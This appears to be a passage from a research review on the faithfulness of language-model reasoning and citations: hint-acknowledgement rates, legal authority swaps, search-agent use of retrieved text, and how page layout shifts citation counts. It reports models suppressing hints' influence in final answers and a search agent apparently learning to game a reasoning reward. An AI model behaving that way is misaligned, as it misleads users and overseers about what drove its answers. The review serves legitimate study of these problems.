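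Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence but systematically suppress it in their answers. At least part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, since answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Keywords are also a crude measure, because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it changed the answer. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

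Only some hints are evidence. Information hidden in a question's metadata may be more like the position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study, which affected people's choices without being a reason for them. An answer suggested by the user is closer to a reason, because the user might know something. The models Young tested acknowledged hints from the user in 53.9% of cases.

Hint tests also leave out cases where the hint agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway, because they count only hints that changed the answer. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This suggests that a model's written reasoning may be even less informative when the outside information is correct.

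Naming a source doesn't show that the answer depends on it. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked seven models to decide legal questions and name the authority behind each decision. The models named the correct authority in 67–100% of responses. The researchers then kept the facts of a case the same but changed the authority, for example by asking about the right to private life in one run and the ban on torture in the other. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, the verdict changed only 30–77% of the time.

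These figures are hard to interpret because the same verdict can be correct under both authorities. The prompt also named the authority in these cases, so a model could mention it just by repeating the question. In another task, the models chose the holding of a US case, and the researchers replaced a precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe". The models changed their choice in at most 22% of cases, but the rest of the text stayed the same, so a careful reader might well have kept the same answer.

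### Reasoning in search agents

In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a judge model decide whether an agent's next piece of reasoning after each search used the search results. The judge found that one version of Search-R1 did this in 68.5% of cases on Natural Questions and 56.4% on questions that required combining several facts.

Another version of Search-R1, whose developers also rewarded it for following a set format, reached only 24.1% on Natural Questions. It often went straight to its next search without discussing the results. Yet it answered slightly more questions correctly than the other version, 48.8% compared with 48.0%. A model can therefore answer well even when its reasoning barely mentions the evidence.

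Xu and colleagues then added a small reward, partway through training, for reasoning that used the retrieved text. Across seven sets of questions, the average score for such reasoning rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the start of training, the reasoning score rose to 0.766, but only 43.3% of answers were correct. They think the agent was learning to game the reward.

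The score has the same limitation as a support score. An agent could earn the reward by restating a passage and then giving an answer it already remembered.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that newer search agents often start from memory. More than half of their searches were based on ideas that first appeared in their own reasoning, not in retrieved text. When they retrieved a passage that supported the correct answer, they used it in their reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. But the hint tests show that reasoning can omit real influences, so an agent may have been influenced by a passage it never mentioned.

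In another experiment, the researchers removed every passage that supported the correct answer but let the agents keep searching. On average, the agents found the right answer within four attempts for only 6.2% of the questions, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. With search, they evidently failed to give many answers that they could recall without it. The remaining misleading passages may have led them to wrong answers, or they may have abandoned answers they couldn't confirm.

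If confirmation affects whether an agent keeps an answer, the agent may recall an answer from memory and keep it only because a retrieved page confirms it. McCain similarly points out that a person can form a belief for one reason and keep it for another. A citation to the confirming page would correctly identify why the agent kept the answer but would be wrong about where the answer came from.

### Citations in current systems

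The planting tests used one large model from 2024 and several with 7 billion parameters, and the patching study used one with 8 billion. No published test of this kind seems to cover the RAG products that people use in late 2026. Abbas and colleagues say they couldn't test closed frontier models because their method needs token probabilities, which aren't available for those models.

In *CITECHOICE*, the closest experiment on citations, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) built a search agent with GPT-5.4. They selected 113 pairs of web pages that supported the same fact and had appeared in the same search. Without changing the facts, they rewrote one page of each pair either as continuous prose or with headings, lists and tables, and had the model write its answer again. The structured version received an average of 3.12 citations per answer, and the prose version 2.69. It was unclear whether the structure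 also made the model more likely to cite the page at all.

Layout can therefore affect how much credit a page gets, even when its content stays the same. The experiment doesn't show whether the model also relied more on the structured page, because a clearer layout might change what the model reads as well as what it cites.

Selvam and Ghosh also reran 30 of their cases without changing anything, and 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. Khan and Bhuyan's control rate of 0 depended on switching off randomness. With GPT-5.4, some citations would change even if nobody planted anything, so a planting test would have to run each question several times both with and without the planted words. The test can still be used on closed models because it needs only the system's outputs.
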